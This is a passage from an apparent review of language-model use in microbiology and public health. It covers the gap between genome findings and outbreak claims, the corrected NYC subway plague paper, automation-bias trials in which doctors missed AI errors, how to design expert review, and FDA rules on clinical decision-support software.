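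The guidelines account for much of GLEAN's success. In a simpler version with the smaller Qwen model, GLEAN scored 0.632 with no guideline, 0.757 with a short abstract and 0.857 with the detailed text. The same model made the diagnosis and checked it, which is normally a bad arrangement. It was a poor checker without a guideline but became a useful one when given the full text.

A good ranking doesn't make the confident answers safe. Among the half of pancreatitis cases that GLEAN was most confident about, 28% of the diagnoses were wrong, compared with 4% for diverticulitis. The agents probably got more of the pancreatitis cases wrong, so even a good checker had fewer correct answers to put at the top. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5 and said the scores helped them see where to look. Using the scores this way is sensible because the clinician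 still makes the judgement.

Comparing rival explanations could suit resistance testing well. A checker could compare how well a plate fits a narrow-spectrum enzyme and an ESBL, the distinction GPT-4 missed in Zurich. But it would need a written rule for each species and drug, and one that relied on PointFinder would have none for ciprofloxacin in *A. baumannii*.

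## Moving from a laboratory finding to a public health claim

A microbiologist who has checked a resistance gene against a database and a susceptibility test knows a good deal about one bacterium, but not whether it is making the patient ill, whether it has spread to anyone else, or what the hospital should do. A language model will write about all three from the same genome report. Ang and colleagues put such inferences in their highest risk tier.

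Six claims lie between a DNA sequence and a public health response, and each needs evidence that the previous one does not provide:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who has the evidence | What a model might write without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence is in the sample | The DNA fragments, how closely they match, and the database release | Bioinformatician | "The sample contains a toxin gene" |
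| The organism is there | Genetic markers that its relatives lack, and ideally a live culture | Microbiology laboratory | "The station is contaminated with plague" |
| The organism has the trait | A susceptibility test, or an experiment on its ability to cause disease | Microbiology laboratory | "This strain is resistant and highly virulent" |
| It is making a patient ill | Symptoms, where the sample came from, other tests | The treating doctor | "The *E. coli* in her urine is causing her fever" |
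| It has spread between patients | Genome comparisons, plus dates, beds, and shared staff or equipment | Infection control team | "These three infections are an outbreak" |
| A response is justified | The likely harm, the cost of each measure, and the alternatives | Hospital managers or a public health agency | "Ward 6 should close" |

A microbiologist who pastes a genome report into a chatbot gives it evidence for the first claim, and perhaps for the next two. The chatbot has no access to the bed records or the treating doctor, but it will still answer if she asks about an outbreak.

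Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. If each of the five steps from the first claim to the last has a 90% chance of being sound, given that the earlier steps were sound, the whole chain has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being sound. Readers can't tell this from the wording of the final claim.

Among the three similar infections on one ward, the bacteria from patients A and B might have nearly identical genomes, while the one from patient C differs at hundreds of positions. C would then be unlikely to belong to the same recent chain of infection, though a plasmid could still have moved between the bacteria, which would take a separate comparison to detect. If admission records show that A and B came from the same nursing home and were already ill when they arrived, the bacterium probably spread there, and closing the ward would not address the source. Neither the microbiologist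 nor a model could have learned this from the three genome reports alone.

### Plague on the New York subway

Ang and colleagues give a real example of skipped links, from 2015, that involved no language model. For *Geospatial Resolution of Human and Bacterial Diversity with City-Scale Metagenomics*, Afshinnekoo, Meydan and colleagues (2015) swabbed turnstiles, benches, handrails and train seats across the New York subway, and a few places outside it. They sequenced the mixture of DNA in 1,457 samples and used software to match each short fragment, or read, to the most similar sequence in a database.

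Almost half the DNA matched no known organism. The software identified 637 species, and the paper classed 12% of them as known pathogens, including *Yersinia pestis*, which causes plague, and *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax.

As evidence for plague beyond the software's matches, the paper reported reads that matched pMT1, a plasmid that plague bacteria carry. It also reported consistent 20× coverage of a toxin gene on that plasmid, meaning that about 20 reads overlapped each letter of the gene. No New Yorker had caught plague since the sampling began, and the paper concluded that the pathogens were probably normal inhabitants of the city and might even be essential to its environment.

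The paper did include caveats: the subway was mostly a safe surface, the DNA might not have come from living bacteria, and better databases might reassign it to other species. The college's announcement, as R&D World carried it on 5 February, called the microbes mostly harmless but mentioned "DNA fragments associated with anthrax and Bubonic plague". The Daily Beast's headline was "Bubonic plague found in NYC subway", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Plague or anthrax on the subway?* (2015). A spokesman for the city's health department said that whatever the researchers had found, it was "definitely not the plague", according to ConscienHealth's blog post *Bubonic Plague in the NY Subway System?* (2015).

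Among animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, the paper ranked human DNA behind that of the Mediterranean fruit fly and the mountain pine beetle, which was a clue to what had gone wrong. The beetle is unlikely to be common on station platforms. The paper sensibly suggested that the DNA might belong to an insect whose genome nobody had sequenced yet, such as a cockroach, and that the software had picked the nearest relative in the database. Software can make the same mistake with plague, matching DNA from a harmless relative to the plague bacterium.

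Even a well-studied bacterium can produce misleading matches. National Geographic describes a test in which Nick Loman sequenced pure *E. coli* and compared the fragments with databases. Only 61% of the fragments were identified as *E. coli*.

The subway team had calibrated its thresholds on a sample of known bacteria and estimated a specificity of at least 99%. Even that specificity could produce many false positives, because the team was looking for hundreds of species in 1,457 samples. If the figure applied to each species in each sample, a species absent from the entire subway could still be falsely detected in 1% of the samples, or about 15.

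Staff of the city's health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replied in *Lack of Evidence for Plague or Anthrax* (Ackelsberg, Rakeman and colleagues, 2015). In the passages that Retraction Watch quotes, they say the researchers chose "the more sensational and less plausible interpretation of their data". The two obvious explanations for plague-like DNA in a city without plague are that the bacteria are there but harm nobody, and that they aren't there. The researchers had chosen the first. The officials also thought that reviewers who knew about biological threats should have seen the paper before publication.

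The journal published a correction on 29 July, almost six months after the announcement. A list of the changes, which it added in 2016 after readers asked for one, shows how far the claims moved:

| Subject | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plague toxin gene | Consistent 20× coverage | No reads matched the gene |
| Anthrax | "Some evidence", stated in the summary | Very low coverage of the virulence plasmids and no sign of a mutation that often defines anthrax; sentence removed from the summary |
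| Presence of listed pathogens | Evidence of presence at several stations, or dozens | No strong evidence that plague or anthrax bacteria are present |
| Place in the city | Normal inhabitants, perhaps essential | Deleted |
| Better databases | Could possibly reassign the matches to other species | Will probably do so |

The identification of the toxin gene had been wrong from the start. Afshinnekoo, Meydan and colleagues explain in their reply to the officials, *Modern Methods for Delineating Metagenomic Complexity*, that they had examined the wrong part of the plasmid because they relied on annotations from related plasmids and compared different reference sequences.

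Christopher Mason, the senior researcher, told Retraction Watch that the dispute was about interpretation, not the data analysis. This is fair for most of the changes, but the error with the toxin gene was in the analysis. He also said that all the most widely used tools had reported the pathogens. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because tools that rely on similar databases can all return the same wrong relative, much as two chatbots can lack the same information.

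The journal found no intent to mislead, and the paper was corrected rather than retracted. According to a commentary quoted in Improbable Research's *No plague in the NY subway after all (new study)* (2016), the report of plague resulted from misclassified DNA.

The researchers' caveats were mostly accurate, but they did not stop the headlines. A chatbot summarising the same species list for a press office could leave the caveats out, since models often drop qualifications when they summarise research. Putting the limit in the claim itself, as the correction does, would help. "Some DNA fragments resemble plague, but there is no strong evidence that plague bacteria are present" is harder to turn into an alarming headline than "plague found, but no one should worry".

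### Virulence genes and microbiome percentages

A virulence gene helps a microbe infect a host or cause disease. When a genome report lists several of them, a model may call the bacterium dangerous, which skips from a sequence to a trait and often on to a patient. Ang and colleagues want four statements kept apart:

- the gene is present;
- software predicts what it does;
- experiments have confirmed what it does;
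- it matters for disease in this case.

A gene may fit the second statement only because it resembles one that researchers have studied in another species. Even a gene with a confirmed function may do little harm in a bacterium that lacks the other genes it works with.

In a mixed sample, it may be unclear which bacterium carries a gene. The subway samples contained reads matching *Staphylococcus aureus* and reads matching *mecA*, the gene associated with MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists methicillin and related antibiotics. But *mecA* also occurs in *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, a usually harmless skin bacterium, and skin bacteria were especially common on the subway. A model given both names might well write "MRSA is present," but to show that, a laboratory would have to grow a single colony, confirm that it is *S. aureus*, and test it for resistance.

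Microbiome studies can be misread in a different way. They usually report results as percentages, and a species' percentage can rise without any growth. Suppose a patient has 1,000 gut bacteria, and 100 of them (10%) are species X. An antibiotic kills 500 of the other bacteria, so X now makes up 100 of 500, or 20%. A model given only the percentages may write that X "doubled after treatment", although the number of X bacteria hasn't changed.

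If the patient also has diarrhoea, a model can easily make a second, possibly worse error by adding that the growth of X caused it. The antibiotic could explain both the diarrhoea and the change in percentages. Ang and colleagues list further explanations that a reader should rule out, including the depth of sequencing and chance findings from testing many species at once. Measuring the total number of bacteria would show whether X had grown. To show that X causes diarrhoea, researchers would need a study designed for that question.

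### Tests of models on treatment decisions

Researchers have tested models on choosing an antibiotic, one decision near the end of the chain. For example, they have compared GPT-4 with infectious disease doctors.

A newer test comes from a Beijing hospital. In *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called KRAL. The current version of their paper uses models from 2026. They trained a Qwen model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, using the hospital's antibiotic guidance and 710 past patient records. They then tested it on 123 other cases from the same hospital and on 100 cases published in the medical journal *JAMA*. The *JAMA* cases required a diagnosis or next step and covered more than infections.

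Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Version | Hospital cases | *JAMA* cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.748 | 0.509 |
| Untrained, with guidelines to consult | 0.819 | 0.467 |
| Trained | 0.862 | 0.629 |
| Trained, with guidelines to consult (KRAL) | 0.895 | 0.600 |

Training helped on both sets. The guidelines raised scores on the hospital's own cases, but scores on the *JAMA* cases fell slightly. For the trained model, the fall could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that the hospital's guidelines may differ from those behind the *JAMA* answers. If so, a hospital elsewhere should not expect the Beijing score.

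The 0.895 combines the judge's ratings of each answer for correctness, reasoning, fidelity to the case, completeness and relevance, so it does not mean that 89.5% of answers were right. If the five ratings counted equally, an answer that recommended the wrong drug and got full marks for everything else would score 0.8. The judge, a DeepSeek model, had also generated the training examples, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. No clinicians took the same test, so the study cannot show whether KRAL prescribes as well as a doctor.

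Xia and colleagues describe five stages of evidence for AI in this field: tests on existing data, tests on outside data, trials with current patients, studies of use in practice, and proof of benefit to patients or public health. They call the clinical use of language models preliminary. KRAL has not yet reached the third stage.

Kostić, Krpan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar view of tools that predict harm from antibiotics, such as kidney damage from vancomycin. Most of these tools are not language models. Researchers have usually tested them on past records from a single hospital, and they often perform worse at another. Some dosing tools, which combine a patient's measured drug levels with a statistical model, are already clinically useful. Kostić and colleagues see more promise in using the rest to support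 specialists than to decide for them.

They also warn that a tool can rank patients well while getting the size of each risk wrong. A hospital can use such a ranking to decide whom to examine first, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide when a risk is high enough to act on. An outbreak detector would have the same problem.

None of these studies tested whether a model can tell if a group of infections is an outbreak. A prescribing case contains no bed records or information about how many infections the ward normally has, so a good prescribing score is little reason to trust a model's advice on outbreaks. Yet Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* that developers have already built language models into public health monitoring tools. An agency that wants to use one should test it on both past outbreaks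 and quiet periods, because a model that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score on a test containing only outbreaks.

### Harm to a whole population

A doctor who prescribes the wrong antibiotic harms one patient and can usually see that the patient isn't improving, but a wrong public statement reaches people its author will never meet. The subway paper reported annual ridership of 1.7 billion, and many riders could have seen the February headlines without ever hearing of the July correction. And if a widely used model mistakes "similar genomes" for "confirmed transmission", every hospital that gives it the same kind of report may get the same false alarm.

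False alarms take staff away from real outbreaks. Suppose a health department can investigate ten signals a week, and a model raises 40, two of them real. If the signals all look alike, the team will reach only a quarter of the real outbreaks that week, on average. If the model raised eight signals, including the same two, the team could investigate them all. In their letter about the subway, the health officials complained that sensational claims can detract from the quiet work of protecting the city.

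The effect on trust is harder to measure. A scientist quoted in National Geographic objected to announcing a finding and then telling people not to worry, because it makes scientists seem to be hiding something. People who have heard a false plague alarm may pay less attention to a real warning, although the coverage of the subway case contains no evidence that this happened in New York.

Zhou and colleagues held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public who had looked for health information online. The subjects were vaccines, opioid addiction and violence between partners. From the discussions they drew up four groups of risk, which a health agency could apply to a false report of plague:

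| Risk to | What a false report of plague could do |
|---|---|
| Individuals | A rider takes leftover antibiotics, or avoids the subway and misses a hospital appointment |
| Human-centred care | A worried caller gets a chatbot's answer when she needs to talk to a nurse |
| The information ecosystem | Websites copy the claim, and other models later repeat it |
| Accountability | The agency, the model's developer and the laboratory each expect another to issue the correction |

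Twenty people's concerns cannot show how often such harms occur, and none of the sessions was about an outbreak. The taxonomy is still useful for planning because it prompts an agency to consider who will receive a message as well as whether it is true. Zhou and colleagues argue that finding false content is only a first step, since the consequences depend on the health issue and the people affected.

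### When waiting costs lives

A critic of these safeguards can reply that waiting for evidence also does harm. If cases of an infection double every three days, four become 16 during a six-day wait for confirmation. Xia and colleagues cite a global estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. Slow tests leave doctors guessing which drug will work. An infection control team that insisted on proof of every link before acting would often act too late.

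The objection is right about some actions. How much evidence a team needs depends on what the action costs and how much harm it could prevent. Roughly, it makes sense to act now if

*p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability that the outbreak is real, *C* is the cost of acting, and *L* is the harm that acting now would prevent if it is real. Suppose early action on a real outbreak prevents 100 units of harm. Moving a patient to a single room and testing her neighbours costs two units, so it is worth doing if the probability is above 2%. Closing the ward costs 40 units, because other patients lose their beds, so it needs a probability above 40%.

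If one in ten of a model's past signals turned out to be a real outbreak, a new signal would justify the single room and the tests, but not the closure. That rate has to come from the hospital's own count of earlier signals, since a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In practice, drawbacks and benefits are much harder to put into numbers than in this example, especially the harm of frightening people unnecessarily.

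The case for speed therefore supports using models provisionally in ways that prompt someone to look for the missing evidence:

- flagging an unusual group of infections for the infection control team;
- suggesting which stored samples the laboratory should sequence or test first;
- listing which links in the chain still lack evidence;
- drafting a public notice that stays unpublished until the responsible officials have confirmed its claims.

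These uses can save time even when the model is often wrong, as long as the team can keep up with checking its signals. Finding DNA on the subway that resembled plague DNA would have justified calling the health department immediately and searching for markers that only plague bacteria have. The public announcement could have waited for the results of that search.

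## Organising expert review that catches errors

In the upper risk tiers, a qualified person has to read the model's draft before anyone acts on it. This protects patients only if the reviewer notices the mistakes, and experiments show that qualified people often miss them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence is reason to reject it.

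### How often experts miss errors

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medicine name;
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

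When doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, at least 65% missed each of the four errors and only one doctor caught them all, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

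Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Edits to a draft are therefore weak evidence that anyone checked its content.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But the pilots' figures on use and editing don't show how many errors clinicians caught.

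Training does not remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

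| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors were right in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

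Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests wrong advice is worse. Correct AI support made an accurate decision much more likely, but professionals given incorrect support were less accurate than those with no support.

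Experience reduces reviewers' bias towards accepting AI suggestions, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment did not involve a language model, so the bias does not depend on fluent prose.

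Errors that reviewers miss can affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs for the condition.

### Setting up the review

A laboratory can organise review so that errors are easier to catch:

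1. Send each claim to someone qualified to judge it.
2. Put the raw evidence next to the draft.
3. Where the stakes are high, have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the model's.
4. In the top tiers, use two reviewers who work separately.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule written in advance.

**Matching the reviewer to the claim.** Ang and colleagues propose that bioinformaticians judge the software and workflow, microbiologists judge whether the biology is plausible, and resistance specialists judge the inference from gene to resistance. Suppose a draft says that an isolate carries a complete *blaCTX-M-15* gene, is resistant to ceftriaxone, and spread from the patient in the next bed. A bioinformatician can check the first claim and a resistance specialist the second, but the third needs the infection control team. If the draft has room for only one signature, readers will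 assume the signatory checked all three claims. The choice of reviewer also affects automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

The same review reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer who has to open three programs to find the gene's coverage will sometimes accept the draft without checking it. The gene table, the database release and the susceptibility results should therefore be on the same screen as the draft.

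A model's explanation of its answer is not evidence that the answer is correct. Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Devanand and colleagues suggest treating output in their middle tier like information from a reference source or a junior colleague. A senior doctor might still check the patient's chart after hearing a convincing account from a junior.

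**Committing to a view first.** Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the evidence in front of them. Only five of Biro's 20 doctors flagged the reply about the sick child, though they had the patients' messages as well as the drafts. Someone who first reads "probably a stomach virus" may then interpret the symptoms to fit.

For a high-stakes claim, the reviewer can look at the evidence and write a one-line conclusion, such as "resistant to ceftriaxone, susceptible to meropenem, no evidence on spread", before she opens the model's draft. If the two disagree, she has to explain the difference instead of just approving the draft. None of the trials described here tested this order of work, so the argument for it rests on what is known about automation bias. Reviewing this way also takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save, which is a good reason to limit it to the few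 judgements that could change a patient's treatment or trigger an outbreak response.

On-screen warnings require fewer resources. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating that came from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

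The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it does not show which of them helped. The errors were also inserted by people, and other models may catch these more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which they might make too. A laboratory could use such a traffic light to direct a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer should still check cases marked green.

Reviewers need to know in advance how disagreements will be settled. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) set a rule for grading doctors' answers. Two graders scored each case separately, and if their scores differed by more than 10%, they met and tried to reach a consensus. Although the graders had refined their marking scheme on 65 pilot cases, their agreement was only 0.66 on weighted Cohen's kappa. A laboratory should expect even competent reviewers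 to disagree regularly.

When reviewers settle a disagreement by discussion, the senior person may win because she is senior. A third reviewer can decide instead. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of AI-drafted messages in which a third paediatrician resolved differences between two others.

The rule should also specify what the laboratory reports in the meantime. For a claim about a bacterium, the laboratory can report the weaker version, such as "carries the gene" instead of "is resistant". A treatment decision has no neutral version, because withholding a drug is also a decision, so the rule should specify who decides and by when.

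### A form for grading outputs

Ang and colleagues offer a form that gives reviewers more to judge than a general impression. It covers eight dimensions, each with four grades:

| Dimension | Reliable | Partially reliable | Unsupported | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Claims are correct and checkable | Minor inaccuracies, but the main point stands | Key claims lack support | Errors could seriously mislead |
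| Biological reasoning | Cautious and fits the context | Some context missing, no major overclaim | Weak, generic or barely linked to the data | Infers resistance, disease or cause without evidence |
| Hallucination risk | Nothing invented | Minor unsupported wording, easy to fix | Important statements lack support | Invented genes, tools, mechanisms or references could misdirect the analysis |
| Citation fidelity | Real sources that support the claims | Real sources that support the claims only in part | Mismatched or insufficient sources | Fabricated or seriously misleading sources |
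| Reproducibility | Prompt, model, date, output, checks and versions on record | Some of these on record | Too little on record to audit | Nobody can trace, check or reproduce the output |
| Code executability | Runs and gives the expected output | Runs after a minor correction | Fails or is incomplete | Runs but gives misleading output |
| Workflow validity | Sound steps, including quality control | Usable but incomplete | Important steps missing | Invalid analysis that could lead to a false conclusion |
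| Safety-aware interpretation | No unsupported clinical or public health claims | Needs slightly more caution | Too little caution, or no call for expert review | Suggests action without validated evidence or expert review |

Nobody has validated the form. Ang and colleagues say that it has no numerical thresholds or tested scoring rules, and that a reviewer's expertise may influence how she grades.

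It also lacks a rule for combining the eight grades into one. For example, the invented draft that inferred resistance to all beta-lactams and an outbreak threat from *blaCTX-M* would do well on hallucination risk because it contains no made-up gene or reference, and code executability doesn't apply to it. Averaging the grades that apply could make the draft look mediocre when it is dangerous. A simple rule is to give the whole output its worst grade on any relevant dimension.

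Without the word "relevant", harmless text could be rated "unsafe". A correct explanation of a plasmid, for example, would be "unsafe" on reproducibility if nobody had saved the prompt. Ang and colleagues accept that the dimensions matter more for some tasks than for others, so a laboratory should decide which ones count for each kind of task before reviewers start grading.

A hurried reviewer can also tick "reliable" eight times without reading anything. In the high tiers, it would help if she wrote down what she checked for each grade, such as the database entry or the line in the susceptibility report.

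### What a second reviewer adds

The number of errors that get through review depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors she notices. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors stops 35 and misses 15. If a second reviewer with the same catch rate also reads the drafts, and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, she catches 70% of those 15, which leaves four or five.

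The reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose ten of the 50 errors are omissions that neither reviewer would notice, and each reviewer catches 87.5% of the other 40. Each still catches 35 of the 50, or 70%. But after both have read the drafts, about 11 errors remain, including all ten omissions. The second reviewer catches only about four errors that the first missed, compared with the ten or eleven expected if their misses were independent.

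A second reviewer is most useful when she is likely to notice different things from the first. A bioinformatician and a clinical microbiologist may well catch more errors than two microbiologists who trained in the same laboratory. The second reviewer should not see the first one's approval, since it may influence her as much as the model's draft does.

The catch rate matters even more than the number of reviewers. In this table, the 40% is an assumed rate for reviewers in a hurry, and the 33% is roughly what Biro's doctors achieved:

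| Catch rate | Errors left after one reviewer | Errors left after two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 4 or 5 |
| 40% | 30 | 18 |
| 33% | 33 | 22 |

Two hurried reviewers let more errors through than one careful reviewer. A laboratory that can't give two reviewers enough time may do better to give all the available time to one.

It is unclear how much time pressure reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. The registry entry for Qazi's trial, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary the time available. Its doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them. A microbiologist with two minutes per report would probably do worse.

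Time pressure is hard to avoid because institutions often adopt these tools to save time. In a study at NYU, AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply to a patient, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. An extra 20 seconds of checking would cancel that gain, and checking and correcting can take longer. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which the drafts often missed clinical context and sometimes added editing work. If a hospital assigns all the saved time to other work, its staff will have none left for review.

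### When the expert is wrong and the model is right

The calculation also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. If the careful reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct drafts, she adds 19 errors to the 15 she missed, so 34 wrong drafts go out. That is still fewer than the 50 that would go out without review. But if a better model gets only 1% of its drafts wrong, the same reviewer catches seven of its ten errors and introduces about 20, so 23 wrong drafts go out instead of ten.

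Goh and colleagues' trial gives this objection some support. In late 2023, 50 American doctors worked through up to six difficult cases in an hour. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. If the doctors had a better answer in front of them and still scored 76%, a hospital might get better diagnoses by leaving them out. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the objection becomes stronger as models improve.

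However, the doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had refined over several versions, while the doctors typed their own questions. Nine of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had used such a tool at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompt wording may explain the gap. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the doctors without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

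The task matters too. Clinicians had already written up the six cases, so GPT-4 did not have to question a patient or decide which findings to record. In cancer care, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reports that models' recommendations matched specialists' decisions in 93% of prostate cancer cases in one study, but in only 12.9% for invasive procedures in kidney cancer. A mismatch doesn't prove the model was wrong, but another study in that review traced many disagreements to facts missing from the prompt, such as a patient's frailty or what the local hospital could provide. A specialist who overrules the model because the patient is too frail for surgery is improving the decision.

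*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites research suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or use a workflow designed for working with a model. The traffic-light trial is further evidence that the interface affects how well doctors judge a model's advice.

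A doctor can't properly be held responsible for a treatment if she has to accept whatever the model recommends, so she needs the power to overrule it. But if she expects to be blamed for following a wrong recommendation but not for rejecting a correct one, she has a reason to overrule the model too often.

A sensible response is to check reviewers' decisions both when they side with the model and when they overrule it. If a reviewer's first view differs from the model's on a high-stakes claim, she should name the evidence that settles it, and a second person should look at that evidence whichever side she chose. Over time, the laboratory can count how often the reviewer and the model were each right. If reviewers' changes make the output worse on average for one narrow, well-defined task, the laboratory has a reason to change how they review that task. Goh and colleagues' result is too weak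 to justify dropping review of diagnoses, and they warn against reading it that way.

### Signs that review is failing

The easiest warning sign to notice is a reviewer accepting almost every draft. In the illustrative calculation, 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a careful reviewer sends back about 35 of them. A reviewer who sends back only five drafts has caught at most a tenth of the errors. In practice, the laboratory may not know how many drafts are wrong, and a low rejection rate could also mean that the model rarely makes errors.

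Review times can help identify drafts that were approved without being fully read. A 300-word draft takes more than a minute to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves it in 15 seconds hasn't read it all, let alone compared it with the gene table. A long review time is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have left the draft open while she answered the phone.

Planting errors tests more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. A supervisor takes an old report with a known answer, adds a realistic mistake, such as "resistant" where the test result was "susceptible", and puts it among the day's drafts. The software must keep that draft out of the patient's record even if the reviewer approves it. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

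The planted errors should include omissions and overinterpretation as well as obvious slips, because a reviewer can be good at spotting one kind and poor at another. They should also be rare, because a reviewer who finds one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Twenty planted errors in 1,000 drafts would be a reasonable start.

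Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14, her rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, which is too wide to rank one microbiologist against another. Twenty errors are still enough to indicate a problem if the whole team catches only six or seven. The laboratory should then look first at how many drafts each person has to read and what evidence the screen shows.

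## Limiting the model's part in decisions

Reviewers miss errors even in good conditions, so an institution also has to limit the effect a model's wrong answer can have. The highest tier rules out independent decision support, but a signature on the model's recommendation doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the grounds for it. A review counts only if a qualified person can examine those grounds, has time to do so, and is free to reject the recommendation.

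Suppose a hospital is choosing between three versions of a tool for patients like the one with the urine infection:

- one that displays the evidence, with the resistance genes, the susceptibility results and the relevant page of the antibiotic guidelines on one screen;
- one that also recommends a drug;
- one that orders the drug from the pharmacy and then tells the doctor.

With the version that displays evidence, the doctor makes the decision herself, though she can still go wrong if the tool leaves out a result. The version that recommends a drug passes the test if she can see which results and which guideline it used, has a few minutes to look at them, and can choose another drug without asking anyone's permission. The same version might fail on a busy night in the emergency department because she has no time to look. The version that orders the drug fails in every setting. Even if the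 hospital gave her ten minutes to cancel each order, an unread message would count as approval.

### Where American law draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency reads them. In simplified form, they are:

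1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes medical measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
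4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about an individual patient.

The fourth criterion is close to the test in the hospital example. The third criterion excludes tools that advise patients or their carers directly, so the FDA treats those tools as devices.

Several of the FDA's examples show how a small change can move software across the line. Those in the left-hand column must also meet the remaining criteria:

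| Device rules do not apply, or the FDA does not enforce them | Device rules apply |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Estimates the risk of future heart disease | Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
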